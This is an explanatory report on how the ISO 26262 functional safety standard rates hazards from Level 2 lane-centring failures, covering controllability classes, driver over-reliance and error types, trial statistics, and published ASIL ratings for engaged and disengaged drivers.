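# Driver Error and Over-Reliance on Automation in the Functional Safety Analysis of Road Vehicles

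## What does a functional safety analysis do, and what does partial automation ask of the driver?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with the danger from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The main reference for road vehicles is an international standard, ISO 26262. Engineers who follow it list the ways a system could malfunction, estimate how badly each malfunction could hurt someone, and set the rigour of their development work to match. Part of that estimate is whether the driver could still prevent the accident. Partial automation makes this harder to judge, because it steers the car and controls its speed but depends on the driver to keep watching the road.

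Lane centring is a typical component of partial automation. Cameras detect the lane markings, a control module calculates where the car should be, and the steering system continuously adjusts to keep it there. Suppose a car is rounding a long motorway bend at 120 km/h, with lane centring steering and adaptive cruise control managing the speed and the gap to the car ahead, when the control module loses power and lane centring switches off with no advance warning. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) discussed this failure in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency.

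The driver has little time to react. If the bend has a radius of 1,000 metres and the car runs straight on, it is about half a metre off its line after one second and more than two metres off after two. In a lane of normal width, the outer wheels reach the marking after roughly a second and a quarter.

A driver who is watching the road with her hands on the wheel sees the car start to run wide and steers, keeping it in or close to its lane. A driver who is reading a message on his phone has to notice that something is wrong, look up, and work out what the car has stopped doing before he steers. Brewer and colleagues cite a study of lane departure warnings which suggests that a disengaged driver may need about 0.7 seconds to steer after a sound or vibration. Other studies they cite suggest that it takes about ten seconds for the driver's attention to return to the road, during which a car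 at this speed travels more than 300 metres.

The fault, the bend and the speed are the same in both versions. Safety analysts still have to rate the failure, and their rating depends on which of the two drivers they assume.

### The vocabulary of functional safety

The first edition of ISO 26262, ISO (2011), came out in November 2011 and applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), came out in December 2018 and applies to all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. A revision is in progress, and on 14 October 2026 ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes. The standard is not a law, but it has indirect legal weight. Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that a manufacturer facing a product liability claim in the United States has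 a much stronger case if its safety work met or surpassed the industry's best practice.

The standard defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. Several words in this definition have narrow meanings.

*Malfunctioning behaviour* is a failure, or any behaviour that departs from what the designers intended. Lane centring that drops out when it should be steering is malfunctioning. Lane centring that loses the lane because its designers never equipped it to cope with worn paint is not, since every part is doing what the specification requires. (Hazards of that kind belong to a companion standard, ISO 21448.)

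A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, which means injury or damage to people's health, not damage to the car. A *hazardous event* is a hazard combined with a driving situation in which it could hurt someone. For example, loss of lane centring is the same hazard in a stationary queue and on a fast bend, but the two hazardous events are very different.

*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers cannot remove all risk, so the standard covers only unreasonable risk, meaning risk unacceptable under what Schildbach quotes as "valid societal moral concepts".

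A *safety goal* is a top-level requirement that follows from the hazard analysis. Engineers write it as something the vehicle must or must not do and leave the technical solution for later. In the motorway case, the goal might be that a fault in lane centring must not cause the car to leave its lane.

A *safe state* is an operating mode without unreasonable risk. It can be the normal mode, a degraded mode, or "off". Switching off works well for many older functions. If stability control detects a fault in itself and shuts down, the driver can still steer and brake. Schildbach describes a tacit assumption of the 2011 edition that detecting a fault and switching the function off makes the vehicle safe. With lane centring, this assumption holds only if somebody takes over the steering immediately.

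### How a hazard gets its rating

The work takes place in ISO's concept phase, covered in Part 3 of the standard, before anyone has fixed the design details. It begins with an item definition, which describes what the system does, where its boundaries lie and how it interacts with the rest of the car. The hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) comes next.

The analysts first look for malfunctions. The standard does not prescribe a method for this. One method Brewer and colleagues used was a hazard and operability study, in which analysts apply a fixed set of guidewords to each function of the system. Their seven guidewords were loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked function. Applied to lane centring, "loss of function" produces the motorway case, and "incorrect direction" produces a car that steers out of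 its lane under power. The analysts then trace each malfunction to its effect on the whole vehicle and write down the ones that could cause harm.

Next, analysts consider each hazard in a range of driving situations. Brewer and colleagues considered 48 situations for lane centring and 201 for conventional hydraulic brakes. Speed matters a great deal because crashes on fast roads tend to be more severe and harder to avoid, while moderate speeds may occur more often.

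For each hazardous event the analysts then choose a class for each of three factors.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
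| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Severity is an estimate of the injuries the crash would cause if it happened. One method in the standard ties the severity classes to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (the worst). An event is in class S3 if there is a more than 10% chance of a grade 5 or 6 injury. It is in S2 if it doesn't qualify for S3 but there is a more than 10% chance of an injury of grade 3 or above.

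Exposure is a rating of how likely the car is to be in a situation where a given malfunction would be dangerous. The analysts assume the malfunction has occurred, so how often a part fails, such as the control module's power supply, does not affect the rating.

Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. These people include the driver, passengers and anyone near the vehicle, but in the motorway case avoiding the harm depends almost entirely on the driver. Schildbach describes the reference person as an average driver in suitable condition with standard training.

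The three classes together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). QM, for "quality management", is a rating outside the ASIL scale and means that ordinary good practice is enough.

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
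| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Schildbach gives a shortcut, which is to add the three class numbers. A sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Any lower sum is QM, and so is any event with a zero in one of its classes.

Suppose the analysts rate the motorway failure S3 and E4, because a car that leaves its lane at that speed can kill and because cars spend a lot of time on such roads. The bottom row of the table then gives the rating. If they judge that the event is simply controllable by the driver (C1), the rating is B. At C2 it is C, and at C3 it is D. Changing only the assumption about the driver can therefore move the rating by two levels. Under the sum rule, one class of controllability counts for as much as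 one class of severity.

According to Schildbach, the 2011 edition's target for random hardware failures that would violate a safety goal is 10 per billion hours of operation for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL B and C. Going from B to D therefore cuts the permissible failure rate to a tenth, and the demands on the development process also rise.

A hazard takes the highest ASIL it receives in any driving situation, and its safety goal inherits that ASIL. If one goal covers several hazards, it inherits the highest ASIL among them. The engineers then write a functional safety concept, which breaks each goal down into requirements for parts of the system, for example to detect a fault, warn the driver, switch to a backup controller or reach a safe state within a set time. These requirements inherit the goal's ASIL, so an assumption about the driver at the start of the analysis affects the requirements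 for individual components.

### The SAE levels, and what Level 2 requires

The level of automation determines how much the driver still has to do. The usual scheme has six levels and comes from ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which most engineers know as SAE J3016.

- Level 0, no driving automation: the human does all the driving.
- Level 1, driver assistance: the system steers or controls speed, but not both at once.
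- Level 2, partial driving automation: the system does both at once, and the driver must stay engaged and monitor the surroundings at all times.
- Level 3, conditional driving automation: the system does all the driving under some conditions. The driver need not monitor the road but must be ready to take over when the system gives notice.
- Level 4, high driving automation: the system does all the driving under certain conditions and does not rely on a human to take over.
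- Level 5, full driving automation: the system does all the driving under all conditions.

An automation level describes the features in use at a given moment, not the car as a whole. Lane centring alone is Level 1, and adding adaptive cruise control makes it Level 2. If the driver turns both off, the car is back at Level 0. The scheme covers only sustained control, so it excludes lane keeping assistance, which briefly nudges the car back as it nears the edge of the lane, and lane departure warning, which only alerts the driver.

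Levels 2 and 3 can feel much alike to the driver because the car steers and keeps its speed in both. A Level 3 driver may stop watching and wait for a request to take over, but a Level 2 driver must keep supervising and be ready to act at any second, even though she rarely needs to. If lane centring loses power, she must resume steering with no transition period, and she may have to notice the failure herself.

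Brewer and colleagues connect the difficulty of that job to the Yerkes–Dodson law, a psychological principle from 1908 that people perform a task best at a moderate level of arousal. Automation can help a driver under strain, but it can also leave a driver with so little to do that attention drifts. They therefore analysed Level 2 twice, once with an engaged driver and once with one who is not.

The SAE levels describe the role that a system's design assigns to the driver, not what the driver actually does. ISO/SAE give the example of someone using adaptive cruise control who fails to monitor the road. That person still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. Whether anyone is watching the road therefore can't be inferred from the label "Level 2". In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use J3016, the standard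 that defines the levels. They found a mismatch between the clarity it provides and what these groups understand, but add that proposing a clearly better scheme is difficult.

### Over-reliance, complacency, distraction and mode confusion

A Level 2 driver can fail to supervise for different reasons, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

Over-reliance means leaving more of the driving or watching to the automation than it can safely do. The term describes what the driver does, whatever the motive. A driver who knows that lane centring can stop working but answers messages anyway is over-relying on it.

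Complacency is a state of mind in which the driver, after many uneventful hours, expects the system to handle the driving and so checks on it less often than he should. It often leads to over-reliance, which can also have other causes, such as tiredness or impatience to get some work done.

Distraction means that the driver is paying attention to something other than driving. It can happen in a car with no automation, for example when the driver looks for a dropped phone. In a Level 2 car, distraction can also be a case of over-reliance, as when the driver picks up the phone because the car is steering.

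Mode confusion is a driver's mistaken belief about what the system is doing or can do. It can affect a driver who is paying full attention. In the motorway case, lane centring has failed, but adaptive cruise control may well still be running, so the car holds its speed and the dashboard still shows an active system. Brewer and colleagues point out that it is hard to survey the instrument panel and recall what numerous icons mean while steering in motorway traffic, and harder still to notice the significance of an icon that is *not* lit. The driver may therefore wait too long for the car to turn, even while watching the road.

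## How does ISO 26262 classify a driver's error?

Part 1 of ISO 26262, the standard's vocabulary, has no entry for "driver error" or "human error". A driver who keeps waiting for the car to turn after lane centring has failed is making an error in the everyday sense, but the standard defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value or condition and the correct one, such as when a camera module places the lane marking 90 centimetres from the car and it is really 40 centimetres away. A *fault* is an abnormal condition that can make an element fail, and "element" covers systems, components, hardware parts and software units. The driver is none of these, so under the standard's definitions only the machine can have faults and failures.

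Where a driver's error enters an ISO 26262 analysis depends on what the car is doing at the time. If the car malfunctions and the driver reacts too late, analysts count this under controllability. If the driver was already misusing the car in a way the manufacturer could have foreseen, the misuse belongs in the list of driving situations. The standard covers errors provoked by a malfunction only by implication. A driver's error in a car that is working as designed falls outside the standard.

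### Where the error enters the analysis

Clause 6.4.3.8 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) requires analysts to estimate the controllability of each hazardous event and give a rationale. In the motorway case, they would estimate how many drivers would steer in time after lane centring loses power. The controllability class does not depend on why the other drivers fail. A driver who is reading a message, one who freezes and one who turns the wheel too far all count as failing to avoid the harm.

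An earlier clause, 6.4.2.1, requires analysts to describe the situations in which a malfunction would lead to a hazardous event, both when people use the vehicle correctly and when they use it incorrectly in a reasonably foreseeable way. For example, a driver might be following the car ahead too closely when her power brake assistance fails. Her tailgating did not cause the failure, but it left her much less room to stop.

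Tailgating also appears in a note to clause 6.4.3.8, as an example of misuse to consider when judging controllability. Analysts can therefore count it under either exposure or controllability. Suppose that a crash would be in the highest severity class, S3, and that drivers spend 5% of their time too close to the vehicle ahead to stop without full braking power. If the analysts treat tailgating as its own situation, exposure is E3, the class that Annex B of Part 3 gives to situations taking up 1% to 10% of operating time. Hardly any of these drivers could avoid the crash, so controllability is C3 and the result is ASIL C. If the analysts instead take motorway driving in general as the situation, exposure is E4 and the tailgaters are the 5% of drivers who could not avoid the crash. That share corresponds to C2, and the result is again ASIL C.

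The two methods agree because each step on either scale stands for roughly a factor of ten. They stop agreeing if analysts divide the situation too finely. Tailgating in the rain, tailgating at night and tailgating downhill might each take up less than 1% of driving time. Each would then be E2, and the rating would fall to ASIL B although nothing about the car or its drivers had changed. Clause 6.4.2.7 forbids a level of detail that lowers the ASIL inappropriately, and its note suggests grouping similar situations.

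Part 3 has no separate clause for an error that a malfunction provokes. False steering feedback can cause one. In a car with electric power steering, a motor contributes to the resistance that the driver feels in the wheel. If a fault makes the wheel go light in a bend, as it does on ice, the driver may think that the tyres are losing grip and brake hard, and the car behind may hit her. Her reaction would have caused the crash, since the steering could still have taken her round the bend.

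The standard covers this sequence because it begins with a malfunction. Clause 6.4.2.6 requires analysts to identify the consequences of hazardous events, and a note on severity refers to "reasonable sequences of events", which could include the driver's braking. But the analysts have to think of that reaction themselves, because applying the guideword "less than intended" to the steering might suggest a light wheel, but it doesn't suggest a driver braking for nonexistent ice.

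The controllability scale also suits such cases poorly, because it measures how many people could avoid harm in a dangerous situation, and here there may have been little danger until the driver acted. It has no class for reactions that make things worse, so analysts can only count these drivers among those who fail to avoid harm. The closest example in Annex B is a distraction, such as a radio that suddenly gets louder, which ISO puts in C0 on the assumption that drivers will keep to their path.

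Finally, a driver's error may create a hazard when nothing has malfunctioned. Suppose a driver enters a tight bend on a slip road with his hands in his lap, believing that lane centring can manage it. The bend is sharper than the system's specification allows, and the car runs wide. A note to clause 6.4.2.1 excludes hazards that result only from the system's behaviour when nothing in it has failed. If analysts find such a hazard, clause 6.4.2.4 requires the company to deal with it under its own procedures, and ISO 26262 gives no guidance on assigning an ASIL. ISO 21448 covers these hazards and also includes reasonably foreseeable misuse (ISO, 2022).

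The same driver behaviour can therefore fall inside or outside the standard. If a driver is reading a message when lane centring loses power, his inattention is part of the functional safety analysis, but it is not if the system can no longer detect the lane because the markings have worn away.

### The driver whom analysts assume

A note to clause 6.4.3.8 describes the driver analysts should have in mind. This driver is in an appropriate condition to drive (for example, "not tired"), holds a licence, and obeys the law, including the duty to take due care to avoid risks to others.

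The next note adds that analysts should consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and gives tailgating as its example. The two notes are in tension because tailgating is a breach of due care. One way to reconcile them is to start with a careful driver and then add the bad habits that are common in ordinary traffic. On that reading, analysts can't leave out phone use just because it is illegal. They have to ask how common it is among people driving with lane centring switched on, but ISO sets no threshold for "common".

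These notes are not binding, because clause 4.2 treats notes and examples only as guidance. Analysts may therefore assume either an attentive or an inattentive driver without breaching the standard, as long as they give a rationale. The rule on listing foreseeable incorrect use, however, is mandatory because it is in the main text of clause 6.4.2.1. Another note advises analysts to choose the higher class wherever there is reasonable doubt.

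Annex B does include a driver who is not paying attention. One of its examples for C3 is a function "with high automation where driver is not in the loop", meaning that the driver is no longer following what the car is doing. The expected response is no attempt to keep the car on its path. Whether this example applies to Level 2 is debatable, because the system is designed to keep the driver in the loop, but a driver who has stopped watching is no longer in it.

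Clause 6.4.1.2 requires analysts to rate the system as if it had no internal safety mechanisms, so planned safety features cannot improve its controllability class. For example, a chime that sounds when the lane centring system loses power, or a camera that checks whether the driver is looking ahead, does not count at this stage if it is part of the system under analysis. Analysts can count an external measure if it is available and sufficiently independent. ISO gives the example of electronic stability control, which can make a chassis failure easier for the driver to control.

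Warnings come later, in the functional safety concept. Where it applies, clause 7.4.2.3 requires engineers to specify the warnings needed to increase controllability. If they rely on the driver to act, clause 7.4.2.7 requires them to specify the action and the controls available for it. In the motorway case, they would have to state that the driver notices the loss of lane centring and steers, and perhaps how quickly.

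A note to clause 7.4.2.7 comes closest to describing how people make mistakes. It recommends analysing the driver's tasks to prevent overload, surprise or panic, and mode confusion. But the advice is optional, and it comes after the hazard has been rated.

Clause 6.4.4.4 also requires engineers to identify the assumptions behind a rating, including assumed driver actions, and to validate them on the integrated system. This validation could expose a mistaken belief about how attentive drivers are, but it is likely to do so only if participants have had time to get used to the system and start relying on it.

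### The percentages, and what a trial with drivers proves

Annex B gives percentages for the controllability classes as guidance. They refer to average drivers or other people in traffic. The table lists them with some of ISO's examples and the evidence acceptable under the annex.

| Class | Share of people able to avoid harm | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | No figure given | A fuel warning distracts the driver, who keeps to the intended path | No specific test described |
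| C1 | More than 99% | A window closes by itself and the driver pulls an arm away | Expert judgement, since a test might need too many people |
| C2 | Between 90% and 99% | The engine stops driving the wheels in hard cornering and the driver holds the line | A trial with 20 valid data sets, all of which pass |
| C3 | Less than 90% | The brakes fail and the driver has to steer around obstacles | None needed |

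The share of people who fail is under 1% for C1, between 1% and 10% for C2, and over 10% for C3, so the boundaries between classes differ by a factor of ten.

To support a C2 rating for the motorway failure, engineers would choose a scenario, such as a bend of a given radius at a given speed, and define a pass, perhaps as no wheel crossing the lane marking. Then they would switch lane centring off without warning while each participant is driving, and record whether the car stays in its lane. According to ISO, if all 20 data sets pass, the trial proves a controllability of 85% with 95% confidence. The figure of 20 comes from RESPONSE 3, a European project that published a code of practice for driver assistance systems in 2006.

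The figure comes from the probability that all 20 participants control the failure. If a share *p* of all drivers can control it, and the participants are an independent random sample, that probability is *p*²⁰. For *p* = 0.86 this is about 0.05. With a true share below 86%, all 20 would succeed less than one time in twenty. If all 20 do succeed, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least about 86% of drivers could control the failure, which ISO gives as 85%.

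But C2 requires that at least 90% of drivers can control the failure, and a trial in which all 20 participants do so does not prove this. A failure that only 88% of drivers could control should be classed as C3, yet it would have about an 8% chance of passing the trial. To show 90% with the same confidence, engineers would need 29 participants, all of whom controlled the failure. To show the 99% that C1 requires, they would need 299. ISO still accepts the 20-person trial as adequate evidence for C2, and describes 20 data sets as giving "a basic indication of validity".

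The test can also fail a system that should pass. If 95% of drivers can control a malfunction, it belongs in C2, but the chance that 20 drivers in a row succeed is only about 36%. If one of the 20 fails, engineers can show with 95% confidence only that at least about 78% of drivers can control the malfunction. The calculation holds only for a trial that the engineers planned in advance and would have reported whatever the result, so it doesn't apply if a company repeats the trial until all 20 drivers succeed.

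C1 is even harder to support with data. It gives the lowest ASIL of the three classes, so it should need the strongest evidence, but because few companies will test 299 people, the annex allows expert judgement instead. In the motorway case, that judgement can change the ASIL by one level.

A trial's results also apply only to the kind of driver who took part, in the state they were in at the time. Annex B mentions age, driving experience, eye-hand coordination and cultural background as influences on controllability. For partial automation, how long the driver has used the system probably matters just as much. Twenty people driving an unfamiliar test car with an engineer in the passenger seat are likely to watch closely, so their results reveal little about how they would perform after three months of commuting in which lane centring has never failed.

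### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines and work, usually sort errors by what went wrong in the person's thinking or intentions. James Reason's 1990 book *Human Error* gives a well-known version. In a slip, the person has the right intention but carries it out wrongly, for example by pressing the wrong button. A lapse is a failure of memory. In a mistake, the person follows a wrong plan as intended, often because they misunderstood the situation. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or safe practice, usually without any wish to cause harm.

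Part 3 of ISO 26262 instead classifies an error by its relation to a malfunction, regardless of what the driver was thinking. The table shows how both schemes classify four errors that drivers make with a Level 2 system.

| What happens | Human-factors type | Place in ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|
| Lane centring fails. The driver takes the wheel to correct the car's path but turns it too far and enters the next lane. | Slip | A failure to avoid harm, counted in controllability (6.4.3.8) |
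| The driver switches lane centring off at roadworks, forgets having done so, and later lets the car drift. | Lapse | Outside the scope, because nothing has malfunctioned (6.4.2.1, note 2) |
| A faulty display shows lane centring as active when it is off, so the driver does not steer. | Mistake | In scope because a malfunction provokes it, but with no clause of its own (6.4.2.2 and 6.4.2.6 come nearest) |
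| The driver is reading messages on a hand-held phone when lane centring fails. | Violation | Foreseeable incorrect use, counted among the situations (6.4.2.1) or in controllability (6.4.3.8, note 3) |

The two schemes are independent, and small changes to the examples would change where an error falls in the standard. For example, forgetting whether lane centring is on comes into scope if a fault has shut it down. Such lapses are not rare. Shaikh and Krishnan (2013), in *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, cite research in which up to a third of drivers had at some stage forgotten whether adaptive cruise control was engaged.

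Over-reliance does not belong to a single category of the human-factors scheme either. A driver who knows he should be watching the road but answers messages anyway commits a violation. One who believes the car will brake for anything in its path makes a mistake. One who intends to check the road every few seconds but forgets after an hour of quiet driving has a lapse.

ISO 26262 can leave out these distinctions because the ASIL sets how rigorously engineers must develop the electronics, and for that purpose it is enough to know how many drivers would fail to avoid the harm. The reasons they fail matter once somebody tries to reduce that number, and a C3 rating does not identify them. A better arrangement of buttons can prevent slips, and a clearer display can help with lapses, but neither will do much about a driver who has decided to read his messages.

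### Does the standard describe the driver's role?

Shaikh and Krishnan criticised ISO 26262 for not explicitly describing the role of the human user, and added that most research on the standard looked only at the reliability of the electronics. They argued that reliable electronics do not guarantee safety, because the driver must also be aware of the automation and respond to it appropriately.

Taken literally, the criticism goes too far. It dates from the time of the 2011 edition, which already rated hazards by an average driver's ability to avoid harm, as Schildbach describes. The 2018 edition also requires engineers to specify the driver actions they rely on. But both editions treat the driver mainly as the person who responds when something fails. The criticism is stronger if it means that the standard has no model of how drivers behave, what slows their responses, or how automation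 changes their behaviour.

The driver assumed in ISO 26262 is, by definition, not tired. Shaikh and Krishnan's case study, which used a computer model of vehicles in a convoy, shows what this assumption leaves out. In the model, time at the wheel and difficult terrain tire the driver, which lengthens the driver's reaction time and so increases the distance the vehicle needs to stop safely. Shaikh and Krishnan cite estimates that fatigue and sleepiness play a part in 10% to 35% of road accidents in the United States and several European countries.

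In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) make a related point about cars without drivers. They call the standard's safety concept "fundamentally driver-centric" and argue that the controllability classes presuppose an attentive driver. This is usually true, although the C3 example of a driver out of the loop is an exception. For Levels 4 and 5, they propose two additional measures: *transferability*, the car's ability to hand control to a backup system in time, and *predictability*, how well other road users can anticipate what the car will do.

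Neither measure solves the problem at Level 2. Transferability replaces the driver's reaction with that of a backup system, but a Level 2 car still depends on the driver, so the existing classes have to cover the driver's attention.

Some European industry guidance deals with these matters outside functional safety. A code of practice for automated driving from EUCAR (2022), the European carmakers' research council, covers driver monitoring, controllability, mode awareness, trust and misuse in a chapter on human-vehicle integration, and functional safety in a different chapter.

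### The third edition

The current revision will become the third edition of ISO 26262. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a presentation by the British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA, gave the last quarter of 2027 as the likely publication date, subject to change. Besides Part 8, the drafts in ballot include Part 5, on hardware development, and Part 10, which gives guidelines on the whole series. Voting runs until early January 2027.

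ISO is renaming Part 3, which contains nearly all the clauses on the driver, from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". The text was still a working draft in April 2026. No change to controllability or foreseeable misuse appears in the public project listings. The published scope of the draft Part 10 still limits the standard to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour and excludes the nominal performance of the electronics. If the other parts keep that limit, a driver's error in a car that is working as designed will remain outside ISO 26262.

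The revision could still affect the driver indirectly, through the definition of the system under analysis. HORIBA MIRA points out that the standard was written for separate systems, such as braking or steering, while newer cars run many functions on a few central computers. This makes it harder to tell where one system ends and another begins. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes might count as an independent external measure if it has its own hardware, and analysts could use it to argue for better controllability. If the camera's software shares a computer with lane centring, one fault could disable both, and independence would be much harder to argue.

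## How does the safety rating change when the driver has stopped watching?

When analysts no longer assume that a Level 2 driver is watching the road, the rating of most lane centring failures rises from ASIL B to ASIL D. Brewer and colleagues at the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, found this pattern in four of the five hazards they identified. The fifth, in which the system steers the car out of its lane, is ASIL D even with an attentive driver.

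The team analysed a generic system, not any manufacturer's product, and their ratings are not official requirements. But they published their reasoning in detail, so readers can trace an assumption about the driver to requirements for steering motors and brakes.

### Finding and rating the hazards

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) describes the analysis step by step. The system as defined includes the cameras, the control module, the driver's switches and display, and any sensors that check whether the driver is paying attention. It excludes steering and brakes, which the team analysed separately.

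The analysts searched for hazards in two ways. In the hazard and operability study, they applied the seven guidewords to 24 functions of the system and found 153 possible malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard. They also used STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which treats a crash as a failure of control, to look for unsafe actions by any controller, human or machine. In this system, the control module can adjust the car's position and switch lane centring on or off. The driver can operate the on/off switch and resume steering. For each action, the analysts worked out when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, or take it at the wrong time or with the wrong force.

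The analysts found nearly the same hazards with the two methods. With STPA, they also identified a situation in which neither the driver nor the system is steering, and they made it part of a broader hazard, "improper transition of control".

They then rated each hazard in 48 driving scenarios, which combined four speed bands, six types of road, whether pedestrians were present, and whether the driver was making a manoeuvre such as a lane change. In one scenario, lane centring steers too little at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway, and the car leaves the road and hits a rigid object. They gave this case the highest classes for severity (S3) and exposure (E4), as in the motorway example. The controllability class depended on what they assumed about the driver.

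The ratings rest mostly on engineering judgement and experiments with drivers because the analysts had little crash data. US crash databases had no code for lane centring failures. According to NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System Appendices* (2018), the analysts reviewed only 12 complaints from vehicle owners about lane centring or lane keeping assistance.

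### Why the analysts rated Level 2 twice

By definition, a Level 2 driver is always ready to take over. Brewer and colleagues doubted this in practice, partly because of several reports of drivers misusing such systems. They also cited simulator studies in which drivers who had used automation for less than an hour took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than when they drove manually. At 120 km/h, a car travels 27 to 50 metres in that extra time.

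The other two cited reaction times are 0.7 seconds for steering and ten seconds for attention to return. On the motorway bend, a driver who steers after 0.7 seconds has drifted less than 30 centimetres and can stay in the lane, but one whose attention takes ten seconds to return will have left the road long before then.

The shorter time is probably too optimistic for this failure. It comes from drivers who responded to a sound or vibration, but the analysts defined "unexpected loss" of lane centring as a loss without warning. Even with alerts, some cars in that study went about a metre over the line. All these figures predate 2018, and researchers have since learned much more about how drivers behave with partial automation.

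Based on this evidence, the team rated Level 2 under two assumptions, "Driver Engaged" and "Driver Not Engaged". They treated the second as foreseeable misuse. The designers intended the driver to keep watching, but a manufacturer can expect some drivers to stop when the car does most of the driving, regardless of the instructions in the owner's manual.

A system is labeled "Driver Engaged" if its design ensures that the driver stays engaged, and "Driver Not Engaged" otherwise. Brewer and colleagues suggest that analysts should presume the driver is disengaged unless the car can reliably verify engagement. On this view, a manufacturer can't obtain the lower rating just by instructing drivers to supervise.

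This division of cases does not fit well with the ISO 26262 rule against counting internal safety mechanisms. The team's definition of lane centring includes the attention sensors, so under that rule the sensors should not lower the rating. Brewer and colleagues add that a driver-monitoring system would need its own functional safety assessment.

### The ratings for the five hazards

The table gives the ratings from Brewer and colleagues. Level 1 has the same ratings as Level 2 with an engaged driver.

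| Hazard | Level 2, driver engaged | Level 2, driver not engaged | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system steers too little and the car leaves its lane or the road | B | D | D |
| The system steers too much and the car leaves its lane or the road | D | D | D |
| Lane centring switches off unexpectedly | B | D | D |
| Improper transition of control between driver and system | B | D | D (at Levels 4 and 5, only if a person can take over) |
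| Lane centring interferes with other vehicle systems | B | D | D |

The rating rises from B for an engaged driver to D for a disengaged one because of controllability, since a driver's inattention does not change the speed of the car or the object it hits. The team assumed C3, the worst controllability class, for a disengaged driver. With S3 and E4, the B rating implies C1 for an engaged driver, so more than 99% of engaged drivers would have to avoid the harm.

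The analysts therefore moved from one end of the controllability scale to the other without considering C2. Real drivers are a mixture. Suppose that 5% of the people using lane centring are looking away at any given moment, and that none of them would steer in time. Even if everyone else did, only 95% of drivers would avoid the crash, so controllability would be C2 and the rating ASIL C. If more than 10% were looking away, the class would be C3 and the rating ASIL D. Rating Level 2 twice shows the two extremes, but a manufacturer that wants to justify anything below D needs to know how many of its drivers are watching. (Analysts could also count inattention as part of exposure, which raises problems of its own.)

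Excessive steering is different because even an attentive driver may not be able to prevent the crash. If lane centring steers hard enough to accelerate the car sideways at 3 metres per second squared, the wheels reach the lane marking in about three quarters of a second, half a second sooner than when lane centring cuts out on the example bend. The driver also has to work against the steering motor. ASIL D requires a controllability rating of C3, so the team must have judged that at least one attentive driver in ten would fail to prevent the crash.

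That judgement depends on Becker and colleagues' assumption that nothing limits how hard the lane-centring motor can turn the wheel. They note that a real system may have a limit, for example 3 newton-metres, so that the driver can overpower it, although this also restricts how sharp a bend the system can handle. If the limit were independent of lane centring, analysts might justify a better controllability class for an engaged driver, but it would help much less if the driver's hands were off the wheel.

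The table groups driver confusion under improper transition of control, together with giving the driver too little time to take over and failing to switch off when the driver asks. This grouping makes the ASIL B rating for engaged drivers questionable, because a driver can watch the road closely and still be wrong about whether the system is steering. If the fast-road scenario applies here too, the rating implies that fewer than one engaged driver in a hundred would be confused for long enough to crash. The experiments the team cited measured how quickly people respond rather than how often they misunderstand the system, so they do little to support such a low figure.

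In their analysis of steer-by-wire, Brewer and colleagues listed a driver's mistaken reaction as a separate hazard. Steer-by-wire has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so a motor simulates the feel of the road. If that motor gives false feedback, the driver may steer wrongly in response, and the team rated this hazard ASIL B. Analysts can therefore give a driver error its own rating when a malfunction provokes it.

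### What the design needs if nobody is watching

The assumption about the driver also changes what the car can safely do after a fault. The next table shows the possible safe states Brewer and colleagues listed for Level 2.

| What the car does after a fault | Driver engaged | Driver not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts lane centring to certain roads or speeds | Yes | Yes |
| Falls back to lane keeping assistance or lane departure warning | Yes | Yes, perhaps after a transition period |
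| Switches lane centring off after a set time | Yes | Yes |
| Switches lane centring off immediately | Yes | No |
| Slows down and steers to the side of the road | Not listed | Yes |
| Slows down and stops in its lane with hazard lights on | Not listed | Yes |

Immediate disengagement is safe only if someone is ready to steer. The team acknowledge that stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, but they think it may be better than continuing at full speed with a malfunctioning system.

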